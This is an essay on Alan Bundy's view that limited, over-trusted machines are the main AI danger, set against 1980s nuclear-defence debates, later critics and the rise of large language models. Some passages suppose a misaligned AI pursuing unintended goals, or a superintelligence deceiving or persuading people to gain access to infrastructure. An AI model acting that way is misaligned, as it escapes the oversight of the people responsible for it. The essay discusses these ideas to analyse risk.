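# Alan Bundy's argument that over-trusted, limited machines are the real AI danger

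## Bundy's warnings in the 1980s: oversold AI products and missile defence

Alan Bundy (2017), in *Smart Machines are Not a Threat to Humanity*, argued that the danger from artificial intelligence comes from machines that are too dumb for the work people give them, not too smart. He wrote that dumb machines can harm individual people but do not threaten humanity as a whole, and that worrying about super-intelligent machines distracts from this harm.

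Bundy has worked at the University of Edinburgh since 1971, when he arrived after a doctorate in mathematical logic. His field is automated theorem proving, the writing of programs that find mathematical proofs. At every step, such a program has too many possible moves to try them all. Bundy's best-known answer is proof planning, in which the program first works out the general shape the proof should take, then searches for the details inside that plan. He thinks machines can reason. In an interview for Archives of IT, *Professor Alan Bundy CBE* (2020), he said that it is a red rag to a bull when somebody tells him something could never be automated.

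Four terms recur in Bundy's argument. Narrow AI performs well at one kind of task, such as playing chess, but cannot do others. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) would be able to do any intellectual task a human can. The singularity is the supposed point at which AI exceeds human intelligence, after which it might improve itself ever faster. A human in the loop is a person who must approve, or can cancel, a machine's decision before it takes effect.

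Bundy thinks the singularity is an ill-conceived idea and that AGI is possible in principle but a long way off. He allowed one exception to his claim that dumb machines leave humanity safe: people might be stupid enough to let one fire weapons of mass destruction without human approval. He drew this example from experience, having argued in the 1980s against a system of roughly that kind. In the same decade, he worried about AI companies that promised more than they could deliver.

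### A code of practice for AI vendors

The Lighthill Report of 1973, a hostile review of AI research, led to a cut in British funding, and Bundy recalls that the permanent staff of his department at Edinburgh fell from six to four. By the mid-1980s the field had money again, this time from companies selling expert systems, programs that apply a human specialist's rules to a task such as diagnosing a disease or locating mineral deposits.

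Bundy took his worry to the main international AI conference in 1985 with *Raising the Standards of AI Products*, a paper he wrote with Richard Clutterbuck of the School of Social Sciences at the University of Sussex. They accepted that honest attempts would sometimes fail, as in any technology, but feared that "charlatans and incompetents" would cash in on the fashion for AI with overrated or useless products. The public might then dismiss the whole field as a confidence trick, and good companies and university groups would fail along with the bad ones. Bundy and Clutterbuck admitted that this was a selfish reason for wanting high standards. A perhaps more important reason, they thought, was that society had a right to protection from harmful products and the companies that sold them.

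Their remedy was an international association of AI companies that would police its own members. A firm would have to show good products and real expertise to join, and could then advertise its membership. A panel would hear complaints from dissatisfied buyers and from any member of the public with a legitimate interest, including an outside expert who believed that a product would harm society. It could admonish a member publicly, order compensation or expel the firm. An expelled company could keep trading but could no longer advertise membership. The panel would act on complaints rather than inspect products in advance, because small new firms could not pay for inspections and most AI experts had better uses for their time.

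The panel would judge complaints against a code of practice. Under it, a vendor had to describe to customers, as accurately as the state of the art allowed:

1. what the product does, with its scope, limitations and reliability;
2. its known bugs;
3. the consequences if it fails;
4. how much the user must interact with it, in what way and at what cost;
5. the skill and knowledge the user needs;
6. its requirements in hardware, software, memory and running time;
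7. the maintenance it needs and the cost of that;
8. any social, economic or legal implications that the vendor can assess.

Most of this list is what a careful buyer would ask anyway, as Bundy and Clutterbuck pointed out. But they also attached a condition to the whole list, that the vendor should take account of what the intended customer was likely to expect. A firm can say nothing false about a program that handles some English sentences and still leave the buyer believing that it handles English in general, so the vendor had to say which sentences the program could not understand. Bundy was already concerned with the over-trust that would be central to his 2017 article, though in 1985 he blamed it mainly on sellers and in 2017 mainly on people's habit of inferring general intelligence from a narrow skill.

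Bundy and Clutterbuck admitted that it would be difficult to decide when a claim is exaggerated. Nobody expects a diagnostic program to be right every time, and a program that works only on slight variations of the standard demonstration is a con, but many products fall between these extremes. A vendor who claimed that a product could understand any English input might quibble over the word "understand". It was also unclear whether the panel should judge a claim by what the vendor had intended or by how a reasonable customer would take it, and a vendor might refuse to describe a product's limits, arguing that this would reveal trade secrets. Bundy and Clutterbuck offered no definition of exaggeration. They proposed to borrow the lawyers' method, in which a loosely worded code and a growing stock of decided cases gradually show what a reasonable vendor does, though they conceded that this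 would take a long time.

Their scheme also left the burden of proof with the customer. That was tolerable in 1985, when most buyers of AI products were AI practitioners who could test the products. Bundy and Clutterbuck foresaw that customers would become less expert as the market grew, and said the association might then have to take a more active role. Customers did become less expert, which is one reason some of the eight points are now legal duties in some places.

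The scheme's designers acknowledged another gap in it. Neither their association nor academic peer review had any power over government bodies such as the military. Yet the worst misleading claim they could think of was that somebody had built, or could build, an acceptably reliable computer system for deciding when to fire nuclear missiles.

### Launch-on-warning and the moonrise

Launch-on-warning means firing nuclear weapons when sensors indicate an attack, before any warhead has landed. The policy is attractive because missiles still on the ground may not survive to retaliate, but it leaves little time to decide. In the early 1980s NATO and the Warsaw Pact both installed medium-range missiles within eight minutes' flight of their targets, and some planners hoped that expert systems could make a judgement that people were too slow to make.

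Henry Thompson, a colleague of Bundy's in the Edinburgh AI department, attacked that hope in the *Scotsman* newspaper in 1984, together with a local group called Computing and Social Responsibility. Thompson's *There Will Always Be Another Moonrise* takes its title from a false alarm on 5 October 1960, when the early-warning radar at Thule in Greenland picked up echoes from the moon and signalled a missile attack on the United States. The Canadian air marshal in command took 15 to 20 minutes to establish that the warning was false, about twice the flight time of the European missiles that worried Thompson.

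The equipment at Thule worked as specified, but its designers had not thought of the moon. Thompson granted that engineers might make perfectly reliable hardware, and even software that matched its specification exactly. But the specification has to list in advance every circumstance that could affect the decision. This is nearly possible for a billing program, and if the program sends somebody a demand for £0.00, the company can apologise and add a rule. Nobody can complete the list for a system that reads ambiguous signals from the whole sky, and nobody will be left to correct it after a mistaken launch. Simulated attacks do not help much, because the people who write them work from the same incomplete list. Thompson concluded that such systems may advise people but must never act without them.

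Bundy had run into a harmless version of the same problem in his own research. His program MECHO solved school mechanics problems stated in English, and it had to decide how to treat each object. For example, a ship is a point without size in a question about relative velocity, but a body with volume in a question about floating. He found that the wording of textbook problems showed which treatment to use, a clue that a radar echo doesn't provide.

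The later record of false alarms supports Thompson's conclusion better than it supports his reasoning. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *The Moon and Nuclear War*, scientists fixed the moon problem within a few weeks, but only because the system was already running when the problem appeared. That fits his reasoning. But in 1980, as PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* recounts, a single faulty chip made American command posts display random numbers of incoming missiles, and officers had to check the raw sensor data to find that nobody had launched anything. That was a hardware failure, the kind Thompson had set aside. Bundy also mentions an alarm caused by a flock of geese, without giving a date or place. Whatever the cause, people had the chance to check before anyone fired.

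Thompson's argument shows that some errors will always remain, but not how often they will occur, so he needs the further premise that for nuclear weapons even a rare error is too many. Suppose, for illustration, that each year there is a 1% chance of a false alarm that nobody cancels and that leads to an accidental launch. If the years are independent, the chance of getting through thirty of them safely is 0.99³⁰, or about 74%, which leaves about a 26% chance of at least one accidental launch. If an officer caught nine out of ten of these alarms, the yearly risk would fall to 0.1% and the thirty-year risk to about 3%, which is far lower but still worrying.

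### The Strategic Defense Initiative

On 23 March 1983 President Reagan announced the research programme that became the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), or "Star Wars", which aimed to shield the whole United States from nuclear missiles. The historian Holger Nehring, in Kandiah and Staerck's *The British Response to SDI* (2005), explains that the weapons were meant to strike missiles throughout their flight, from the boost phase just after launch to their return into the atmosphere. Bundy's objection concerned the boost phase. Satellites would have to detect a Soviet launch and x-ray lasers would have to destroy the missiles on their way up, all within seconds, so there could be no human in the loop. He thought the most likely result was a false positive, a report of an attack that was not happening, and that it would start the war the system was supposed to prevent.

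He skips a step here. Under launch-on-warning, a false alarm launches nuclear missiles at cities, whereas under SDI it fires laser beams at something that is not an attack, perhaps a space rocket. War follows only if the other side takes this for the start of an attack, or if the same alarm also sets off retaliation. That is plausible in a crisis, but it takes more steps than the chain Thompson described. Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility, an American group founded over fears of computer-aided nuclear war, described the link well when it called SDI "an armed early warning system". *From closed world discourse to digital utopianism* (Finn and DuPont, 2020) quotes the phrase from the group's training material for speakers. SDI would give weapons to warning systems that had a history of false alarms, and take away the time to check whether an alarm was real.

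David Parnas, a software engineer and the most famous critic of the programme's software, had a different concern, that nobody could ever be confident a missile shield would work. In June 1985 he resigned from the panel advising the Pentagon on SDI's computing. He did not object to military work, and had spent more than eight years on software for military aircraft. In *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems*, Parnas (1985) argued that large programs become reliable only through use and repair. Programmers flew out to Navy ships by helicopter to fix them, and left debugging notes on the walls of computer trucks in Vietnam. A missile shield would get its first realistic test in war, against targets and decoys that the enemy could alter on the day, and the fighting would be over before anyone could correct the code.

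Parnas worried mainly that the shield would fail during a real attack, while Bundy worried that it would act when there was no attack. This difference matters for policy because someone who accepts only Parnas's point might still build the system as an expensive gamble, whereas someone who accepts Bundy's should refuse to switch it on. The two objections overlap, since Thompson also said that such systems cannot be tested live, and Parnas also noted that the speed of events left little room for people to intervene.

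Bundy wrote in 2017 that he was among many computer scientists who "successfully argued" the case against SDI. He added that a group from Edinburgh met Ministry of Defence scientists working on SDI, who admitted that they shared the group's analysis, and that the Americans then quietly made the programme more sensible.

Not everyone in his profession agreed. John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, objected in a July 1985 note that no law of computer science rules out verifying even the most complex programs (*Computing for SDI*, SAILDART archive). *Speaking as scientists*, a study of the controversy, reports that physicists found some common ground in the laws of nature, while computing professionals remained divided between theory and practice.

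The British government showed little interest in outside advice on SDI. In December 1985, Margaret Thatcher was asked what scientific opinion she had sought outside government on its feasibility before signing a research agreement with Washington. She answered "None", according to Hansard (1985), the official record of Parliament. A month later the Defence Secretary, George Younger, told MPs that it was too early to judge the outcome of the research. He had not yet read a letter, sent to the Prime Minister the previous October, in which 60 scientists at Imperial College called any conceivable Star Wars technology unfeasible (Hansard, 1986).

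Officials met Henry Thompson on 20 December 1985 to settle the topics for a further meeting with staff from the AI department, as a minister confirmed in Hansard for 19 February 1986. That meeting took place in Edinburgh on 19 June 1986. The MP Tam Dalyell then asked what the ministry had concluded from the papers by Thompson, Jane Hesketh, Robin Milner and Philip Odor. The reply, in Hansard for 15 July 1986, was that the technical content had impressed officials and that the government's policy was still to support the American research and promote British participation in it.

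Bundy is not named in that exchange. This proves little, because Dalyell was listing only the people who had presented papers, and the delegation came from Bundy's own department, as Bundy describes. "Impressed" does not mean "agreed", though scientists may well concede in a meeting what a minister will not concede in Parliament. The evidence for the private admission is Bundy's memory, thirty years later. The minister's answer shows that the British position had not changed four weeks after the meeting.

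Historians attribute the programme's decline to the end of the Cold War, which Bundy's account leaves out. Nehring writes that missile defence dropped out of public debate when the Cold War ended and returned when George W. Bush took it up in 2001. Finn and DuPont write that the American computer professionals' group, which had criticised the programme, broadened its work as nuclear tensions eased, and that by the early 1990s its main concern was civil liberties. Bundy and his colleagues may have had the stronger technical argument, but there is little sign that it stopped Star Wars.

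### Golden Dome and nuclear launch in 2026

President Trump revived the idea of a national shield by executive order in January 2025. Golden Dome is meant to combine sensors and interceptors, some of them in space, against threats from drones to hypersonic weapons, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Golden Dome Details Begin to Emerge*. In February 2026 a senior Pentagon official spoke of automating the command network that links sensors to shooters, according to Breaking Defense's *To overcome Golden Dome affordability hurdle, DoD needs acquisition reform, AI* (2026). One industry speaker, in Defense One (2025), wanted to move people from "in the loop" to "on the loop", with software recommending intercepts and a crew of two supervising where a dozen work now. The declared policy on nuclear launch is stricter. The United States has committed to keeping that decision in human hands,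 and France and Britain have made similar pledges, according to the Science Museum Group's *AI can't be trusted with nuclear weapons*. An American official has called on Russia and China to do the same.

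## The 2017 article: machines that are too dumb, not too smart

Bundy finished the article in June 2016, after a run of warnings from famous people that AI might destroy humanity. Stephen Hawking told the BBC in December 2014 that full artificial intelligence "could spell the end of the human race", and Elon Musk and Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak voiced similar fears. These warnings drew on two older predictions. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good wrote that machines more intelligent than people would build machines more intelligent still, in an "intelligence explosion". Forty years later the inventor Ray Kurzweil dated the singularity to about 2045. He used Moore's Law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years, to estimate when computers would rival the speed and memory of the human brain.

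### The argument in five steps

The answer that Bundy gave to these predictions runs as follows:

1. Faster hardware does not by itself produce intelligence. AI also needs new algorithms and new concepts, and Moore's Law predicts neither.
2. Intelligence has many dimensions, so there is no single scale on which machines are climbing towards people and will one day pass them.
3. The successes of AI are narrow. Each system is brilliant at one task and useless at everything else.
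4. People see the brilliance and infer a general ability that is not there.
5. They therefore use AI systems outside their scope, the range of cases that the designers built and tested them for, and the systems fail and hurt somebody.

The idea of many dimensions comes from Aaron Sloman, a philosopher and AI researcher, who described a space of possible designs for minds. A chess program occupies a point in that space where no animal has ever been. This is a good objection to the picture of AI overtaking first the mouse, then the chimpanzee, then us, but it does not show that people are safe. A machine could still surpass us on every dimension, just as one decathlete can beat another in all ten events. A machine that was outstanding at designing AI systems and bad at everything else might also be enough to start Good's intelligence explosion. Bundy's argument therefore depends mostly on the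 claim that AI is narrow and will remain so.

Bundy gave four examples of such narrow machines. Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, beat the world champion Garry Kasparov but could not move the pieces on a physical board. Bundy dated this win to 1996, but Deep Blue lost that year's match and won the rematch in 1997, the date Floridi (2016) gives. Boss, a driverless car from Carnegie Mellon University and General Motors, won a Pentagon-sponsored race in simulated city traffic in 2007, but it could only drive. IBM's Watson won the television quiz *Jeopardy!* in 2011. IBM was adapting it for health care, publishing and a talking toy, but Bundy expected each version to be as narrow as the original. AlphaGo, from Google's DeepMind, beat the Go champion Lee Sedol by four games to one in March 2016, but it also needed a person to place its stones.

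One way to build a general system might be to join narrow ones with a "Big Switch" that passes each task to the right specialist program. Bundy reported that researchers generally think this inadequate, because people combine several kinds of thinking on a single task. A doctor who breaks bad news, for example, uses medicine, language and knowledge of people at once. Bundy also thought that AGI would need common sense, and cited a 2015 survey by Ernest Davis and Gary Marcus that found progress in reasoning about time and space but many problems still unsolved. He had lived through so many cycles of hype that he did not expect the latest one to deliver what the others had not.

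Even a full understanding of the human mind would not change Bundy's forecast. He borrowed an analogy from Maggie Boden, a philosopher of cognitive science. We know how birds fly and could build ever more accurate artificial birds, but each improvement would cost more than the last, and we already have aeroplanes, helicopters and paragliders. In the same way, Bundy expected "a zoo" of different machines, each with the intelligence its task requires. His argument depends on cost, so it fails if one general system turns out to be cheaper than many specialised ones.

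Bundy argued that people over-trust these machines because, until recently, every intelligent thing anybody had met was an animal, and animals are generalists. Someone who plays Go at world level can also hold a conversation and cross a road, so people naturally assume that AlphaGo is clever in other ways too. Bundy cited no psychological study for this, but it explains why he thought AI needed special care even though all software has bugs, since nobody expects a payroll program to give medical advice.

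### The heart-disease program and the cancer patient

Bundy gave his clearest example in the 2020 interview with Archives of IT. If a patient with cancer consults a medical system that diagnoses heart diseases, the system will report a peculiar kind of heart disease, because it can diagnose nothing else.

Some arithmetic shows how it can do this with apparent confidence. Many machine-learning programs give each possible answer a score and then turn the scores into probabilities with a function called softmax. For three answers with scores s₁, s₂ and s₃, the probability of the first is

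p₁ = e^s₁ / (e^s₁ + e^s₂ + e^s₃)

where e is about 2.718. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the program knows three heart conditions and that the cancer patient's symptoms earn them scores of 4, 1 and 0. The three powers of e are 54.6, 2.7 and 1, which add up to 58.3, so the probabilities are 0.936, 0.047 and 0.017. The doctor sees a 94% probability of the first condition.

Softmax makes the three probabilities add up to 1, so 94% is at best the probability that the patient has the first condition, given that they have one of the three. If there is only a 10% chance that they have any of the three, the chance that they have the first is about 9%. Softmax also uses only the differences between scores, so scores of −6, −9 and −10 would produce the same probabilities, even though low scores for all three might have suggested that none of them fitted.

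The designer can add a fourth answer, "none of these", but the program then has to learn to recognize it from examples of everything else that can be wrong with a patient, and nobody has a complete set. The designers of the radar at Thule likewise did not account for the moon. Thomas Dietterich, a machine-learning researcher, raised the medical problem in a 2015 Communications of the ACM video, *Rise of Concerns about AI*. He said that a system has to be ready for a patient with a new disease, and called such "unknown unknowns" the big challenge.

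Bundy's favourite story describes a failure that is harder to catch. The American army wanted a program to tell American tanks from Russian ones, and the program did well in tests. Then somebody realised that it was responding to the quality of the photographs, which were sharp close-ups for the American tanks but not for the Russian ones. Bundy was unsure how anyone found this out, and the story may be a legend, but programs do learn shortcuts of this kind. The heart program fails when it is used on a patient it was not meant for, whereas the tank program fails at the job it was built to do. Tests miss the fault because the test photographs have the same difference in quality, and a warning against using the program outside its scope would never be triggered.

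### Four remedies

Bundy asked for four things. An AI system should contain a model of its own scope and limits, so that it can detect a case outside them and warn the user to get help or stop. Designers should have a duty to ensure that their systems give these warnings. A system should be able to explain its reasoning in terms users can understand and accept. Finally, software engineers need better ways to verify AI systems, whose open-ended behaviour makes them hard to check. If a system improves itself, the checks, warnings and explanations must all improve along with it.

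In 1985 Bundy and Clutterbuck wanted the vendor to describe a product's limits to the customer. In 2017 Bundy wanted the product itself to warn users when they need it. This helps users who never read the manual, but it is technically much harder. A vendor can easily write that a program covers only heart disease, but to recognize from the symptoms that a patient has a different problem, the program needs some of the knowledge it lacks.

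The case for explanations is strongest in medicine. In November 2016, while the article was awaiting publication, Bundy assessed a White House report on AI. In *Review of "Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence"*, Bundy (2017) wrote that doctors take professional responsibility for their decisions, so they cannot accept a machine's diagnosis without some account of the reasoning behind it. The White House report admitted that such explanations are hard to extract from statistical machine learning, and Bundy complained that it did not discuss how to address this. But an explanation will not always help. If a cancer patient had breathlessness and chest pain, the heart program could explain that these symptoms fit heart disease, and the doctor might well accept the wrong diagnosis.

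Bundy liked most of the report, especially its focus on narrow systems, which he called "idiot savants", rather than the singularity. He was more pessimistic than the report about jobs. He thought AI would probably destroy many more jobs than it created, at least at first, and that society might adjust too slowly to avoid a period of mass unemployment.

In the article, Bundy was more hopeful about work. Because each system automates one narrow task, a service such as legal advice would need a coalition of them. People would coordinate the systems, notice when one couldn't handle a task and deal with unusual cases themselves. Each worker would produce far more, services would become cheaper, and people might buy more of them. He thought it was an open question, more political than technical, whether everyone would have a satisfying job and a living income. But the new jobs depend on people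 noticing when a machine can't handle a task, and he argued that people are bad at this, so the coalition is safe only if the remedies work.

### Danger to individuals and danger to humanity

The press soon blurred Bundy's distinction between danger to individuals and danger to humanity. Motherboard summarised his view as "Crappy AI is more likely to be our downfall". Bundy repeated the distinction in the magazine that year, in a reply to a letter from a reader, Myriam Abramson.

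Bundy's own article does not keep to the two-way choice between harm to individuals and harm to humanity. Besides the exception for weapons of mass destruction, which he illustrated with the Strategic Defense Initiative, he cited the "flash crash" of 2010, when very fast trading programs showed how vulnerable society was to a financial collapse. He even called the automation of most jobs "another potential existential threat". Neither mass unemployment nor a stock market crash would kill everyone, but both harm whole societies, which fall between the two categories.

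The weapons exception is a bigger problem for Bundy's claim because it makes the danger depend on what a machine controls. In *Rise of Concerns About AI*, the article that accompanied the video, Dietterich and Horvitz (2015) wrote that an autonomous system with access to large weapons systems, or to equipment that can make billions of biologically active molecules, "would not need to be particularly intelligent to pose risks". This leaves Bundy with the weaker claim that a dumb machine cannot threaten humanity unless people put it in charge of something that can.

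Sceptics have said much the same about smart machines. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) call this the Checkpoints for Intervention Argument, which holds that a superintelligence could do mass harm only with access to the right infrastructure, and that people can refuse it that access. They reply that a superintelligence might get access anyway, by persuading or deceiving people. A dumb machine has only the access people give it, but this difference doesn't help Bundy, because it makes the smart machine the greater danger to humanity. To keep his conclusion, he has to rely on the claim that superintelligence is a long way off.

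### Are all the threats due to dumbness?

Dietterich and Eric Horvitz, a researcher at Microsoft, had already answered Hawking and the others in the same magazine. They judged an intelligence explosion unlikely because it conflicts with what computer scientists know about the limits of learning and reasoning algorithms. They then described five kinds of nearer-term risk. To Bundy, it seemed paradoxical to play down one threat from AI while listing others, but he resolved this by saying that the listed threats come from AI being too dumb.

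Some of the risks Dietterich and Horvitz described come from machines' limits. Under bugs, they included AI systems that misbehave in situations nobody foresaw, which is Bundy's own worry. Limits only partly explain the risks of what they called shared autonomy, where control passes back and forth between a person and a machine. Airline accidents have happened when pilots took over from an autopilot without understanding the situation. The autopilot may hand over control because of its limits, but a pilot has less reason to stay alert when the autopilot almost never fails, so improving it can make the handover worse.

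Dietterich and Horvitz named another risk after the Sorcerer's Apprentice. A passenger tells a driverless car to get to the airport as quickly as possible, and it drives at 125 miles per hour. Bundy can fairly call that car dumb, since it does not grasp what the passenger meant. But Dietterich and Horvitz added that many stories about out-of-control superintelligences are variations on the same theme. In these cases the AI system is misaligned, meaning that it pursues something other than what its developers or users intend, and a misaligned system can still be extremely good at planning. Yampolskiy (2021), in *AI Risk Skepticism*, makes this reply to people who say that a truly capable AI would not make dumb mistakes. He also lists "Real threat is AI being too dumb and making mistakes" among the sceptics' objections, but leaves it for future work. The same reply applies to that objection,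 because more intelligence makes a machine with the wrong goal more dangerous.

Cyberattacks fit Bundy's description badly. Dietterich and Horvitz had in mind criminals who tamper with an AI system, for instance by altering the data it learns from. The harm comes from the criminals' malice, and Dietterich and Horvitz said that AI is as vulnerable as any other software, though one could call the system dumb for not noticing the tampering. Their last category, the effect on wages and jobs, does not fit at all, since they attributed it to "increasingly competent automation".

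People can also use an AI system as a weapon, a kind of misuse that was not on the list. Swoboda and colleagues describe a 2022 demonstration by Urbina and colleagues, who easily repurposed a system for designing medicines to generate thousands of potential chemical weapons, some possibly deadlier than any known agent. The system was as narrow as AlphaGo. It was dangerous because it was good at its one task, not because anyone over-trusted it or because it operated outside its expertise. Bundy's choice between too smart and too dumb leaves out this possibility.

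### Does talk of superintelligence distract from present harm?

Bundy gave no evidence for his claim about distraction. Hoes and Gilardi tested a version of it in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), using three online experiments with 10,800 people in total. They registered their hypotheses in advance. The first experiment, in February 2024, had 3,000 Americans. The second, that May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans.

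One group of participants read five news headlines, with opening lines, about AI as a threat to human existence. A second group read five about immediate harms, a third read five about benefits, and a control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* to keep the tone constant. Everyone then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes or, in the later experiments, how likely the outcomes were and how much they would matter.

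The frightening headlines had an effect. They raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. If they also distracted people, ratings of the immediate risks should have fallen. The changes in those ratings were:

| Rating of immediate risks | Experiment | Scale | Change | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
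| Capability | 1 | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | under 0.01 |
| Capability | 3 | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood | 2 | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact | 2 | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The P value, adjusted here for the number of tests, is the chance of a result at least this large if the headlines had no effect, and researchers usually want it below 0.05. Six of the seven changes go against Bundy's argument, though only one of the six is clearly more than noise. The seventh, a fall of 0.42 in how much people thought the immediate harms would matter, fits his argument, but its P value is just above 0.05. Hoes and Gilardi did not find this fall again in the third experiment, which was larger and had each participant rate every statement instead of one per category.

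This is good evidence that a few alarming headlines don't make people dismiss present harms, but Bundy's claim was broader. He was talking about a public debate that goes on for years. Survey respondents can also worry more about everything at once, while a government or a laboratory has a fixed budget. The immediate harms in the study were ones such as bias, misinformation and job losses, whereas Bundy was mainly concerned with misplaced trust.

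Swoboda and colleagues also found little sign that talk of extinction had distracted governments. In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risk from the largest models. President Biden's executive order on AI covered bias, fraud and job losses, and groups working on AI ethics kept their funding while talk of extinction grew. One of the paper's authors works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on existential risk, but anyone can check these facts about policy and funding. They do not show what would have happened without the talk of extinction, and Swoboda and colleagues accept that some trade-offs are real. For example, cleaning biased text out of training data may do nothing about a machine that escapes control.

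Bundy's own proposals involve less of a trade-off than most between guarding against limited machines and guarding against superintelligent ones. He had praised the White House report for ignoring the singularity, and one reason the report gave for doing so was that the immediate actions should be the same whether or not the singularity ever comes. Someone who feared superintelligence would also want machines that recognise their limits, and checks that keep up as those machines improve themselves.

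## Has AI stayed narrow? Replies to Bundy and the record to 2026

The first people to challenge Bundy's claim that AI would stay narrow were readers of the magazine that published it.

### The letters of 2017

In her letter, *Consider Indirect Threats of AI, Too*, Myriam Abramson complained that Bundy had reduced the field to four systems. Each was built to do one thing, so their narrowness could not show that smart machines were harmless. She pointed instead to deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks, which had brought image and speech recognition close to human performance on some tests. From there she could imagine general intelligence soon spreading through communication networks and household devices.

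In his reply to Abramson, Bundy said that AI systems were narrow because nobody had yet achieved AGI, "a goal that still looks distant", and not merely because they were designed that way. He added that her letter illustrated his main point, that people extrapolate too easily from a spectacular success in one area to success everywhere.

On the evidence available in 2017, Bundy had the stronger argument. A speech recogniser is as narrow as a chess program, and a longer list of narrow successes doesn't add up to a general one. But Abramson also expected new methods to reduce the need for labelled data, which a person has already marked with the right answers, and this turned out to matter more than her examples. She was right that the need for labelled data was holding AI back, although the method that reduced it was not the one she named, in which two networks train against each other.

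In *AI Dangers*, the companion article to Bundy's, Dubhashi and Lappin (2017) described the same bottleneck. They wrote that almost all the recent advances needed large amounts of labelled data, while most data has no labels, and they judged a singularity exceedingly unlikely for the foreseeable future. Unlike Bundy, they thought the real danger from AI was mass unemployment.

Martin Smith of McLean, Virginia, answered both articles in a second letter, *Address the Consequences of AI in Advance*, which Communications of the ACM printed in March 2017 without a reply. Smith accepted that faster chips do not by themselves produce human-like intelligence, but he thought computer science might be "just one conceptual breakthrough away" from AGI. Once somebody worked out the architecture of general intelligence, engineers could quickly apply the computing power, sensors and algorithms they already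 had. Smith thought the breakthrough might come tomorrow or in ten years, so it was not too early to study the consequences.

Bundy could have agreed with most of this. He too believed that nothing in human cognition was beyond science, and that whoever understood it could imitate it. He and Smith disagreed about what to do when the date of a breakthrough is unknown. Bundy took sixty years of disappointment as a reason to expect a long wait, whereas Smith thought a breakthrough might come without notice. Dubhashi and Lappin had themselves written that progress in AI comes in irregular and often unanticipated spurts. They meant this as an objection to Kurzweil's smooth exponential curve, but it also allows for a breakthrough sooner than expected.

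A breakthrough came three months after Smith's letter, in June 2017, when researchers at Google published the transformer, the neural network design behind nearly all later large language models. Smith was wrong that the breakthrough would be a theory of human intelligence, but right that existing technology would quickly do much of the rest.

### Russell on the dimensions that matter

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of the standard AI textbook, attacked a different part of the argument. He objected to how sceptics used the idea that intelligence has many dimensions. In *Human Compatible* (2019) he answered the technology writer Kevin Kelly, who had concluded from this idea that "smarter than humans" is a meaningless concept. Bundy had used the same idea to dismiss the singularity.

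Russell noted that a machine could exceed people on every relevant dimension, but argued that it would not need to. Chimpanzees probably have better short-term memory than we do, even for sequences of digits. By Kelly's reasoning, it would then be meaningless to call people smarter than chimpanzees, even though chimpanzees survive only because we let them.

Bundy is still right that intelligence has many dimensions, and the chimpanzee example relies on this. Russell refutes only the inference that people are therefore safe. A machine could be worse than a child at moving Go stones and still win a conflict with humanity if it was much better at planning and persuasion. But Russell did not show that such a machine was coming soon, so Bundy could still point out that real AI systems were brilliant in one area and useless everywhere else.

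### Bundy's later statements

In his February 2020 interview with Archives of IT, Bundy called the expectation of "these very general intelligences" unrealistic and thought it might cause a backlash. He expected a period of disillusion as users discovered the strange mistakes machine learning systems make, such as mistaking a car for an ostrich. He did not predict another collapse like the one after the Lighthill Report, because machine learning now had commercial successes that people would keep funding. He blamed the exaggeration more on industry leaders, such as Elon Musk, than on academics, and called talk of the singularity "mostly a lot of nonsense".

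Bundy also answered a poll on Metafact, a website that puts questions to experts, about whether AI is an existential threat. *Do AI experts think of AI as an existential threat to humanity?*, by MacDonald, reproduces his answer. Bundy chose "unlikely" and summarised his 2017 article. By MacDonald's count, eight of the ten AI experts in the poll chose "unlikely" or "extremely unlikely". Ten volunteers are not a representative sample of the field, but one of them, Scott Fahlman, gave a reason that can be checked against later events. He wrote that the exciting advances were in recognising patterns, not in planning or in applying general knowledge of the world, and that no AI likely to appear in the next couple of decades could take over. He shared Bundy's worry that people would trust limited systems too much, but thought job losses were the bigger problem.

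Bundy does not seem to have commented publicly on large language models. He made his last dated forecast in the interview, almost three years before the release of ChatGPT, so it predates the systems that tested it.

### How one network learned many tasks

A large language model is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Developers train it to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, in an enormous collection of text. The network gives a score to every token in its vocabulary, and softmax, the function that produced the heart program's misleading 94%, turns the scores into probabilities. If p is the probability it gave to the token that really came next, then

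error = −ln p

A probability of 90% for the right token gives an error of about 0.1, and a probability of 1% gives 4.6. The training program repeatedly adjusts the parameters to reduce the average error. The next word of the text is the answer, so nobody has to label anything, which removed the obstacle Dubhashi and Lappin had described.

Predicting text involves many different tasks, though it sounds like a narrow one, because people write about many different things. To predict the word after "The French for cheese is", a network needs some French. The next move in the record of a chess game depends on the position, and the last line of a worked sum depends on arithmetic. The network uses one set of parameters for all of these, and changes that reduce its error on one kind of text often reduce it on another.

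In 2019, OpenAI's GPT-2 could do a little translation and summarising without specific training for either. GPT-3 followed in May 2020, three months after Bundy's interview. It had a similar design but more than a hundred times as many parameters, and it could often pick up a new task from a few examples in the user's request. This is a problem for the first step of Bundy's argument. He was right that AI needed new algorithms, and the transformer was one, but once researchers had it, more computing power took them much further than he had allowed for.

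Developers then trained the models to follow instructions, using answers that people wrote and rated. Later they set the models problems that a computer can mark, such as sums or programs that must pass a test, and reinforced the reasoning that led to right answers. *The Paradigm Shifts in Artificial Intelligence*, which appeared in the same magazine as Bundy's article, describes the result as AI's change from an application to a general-purpose technology. A general-purpose model, meaning a single trained model that people use for many unrelated tasks, fits neither of Bundy's categories. It is far too broad to be narrow AI but, unlike AGI, it need not do everything a person can.

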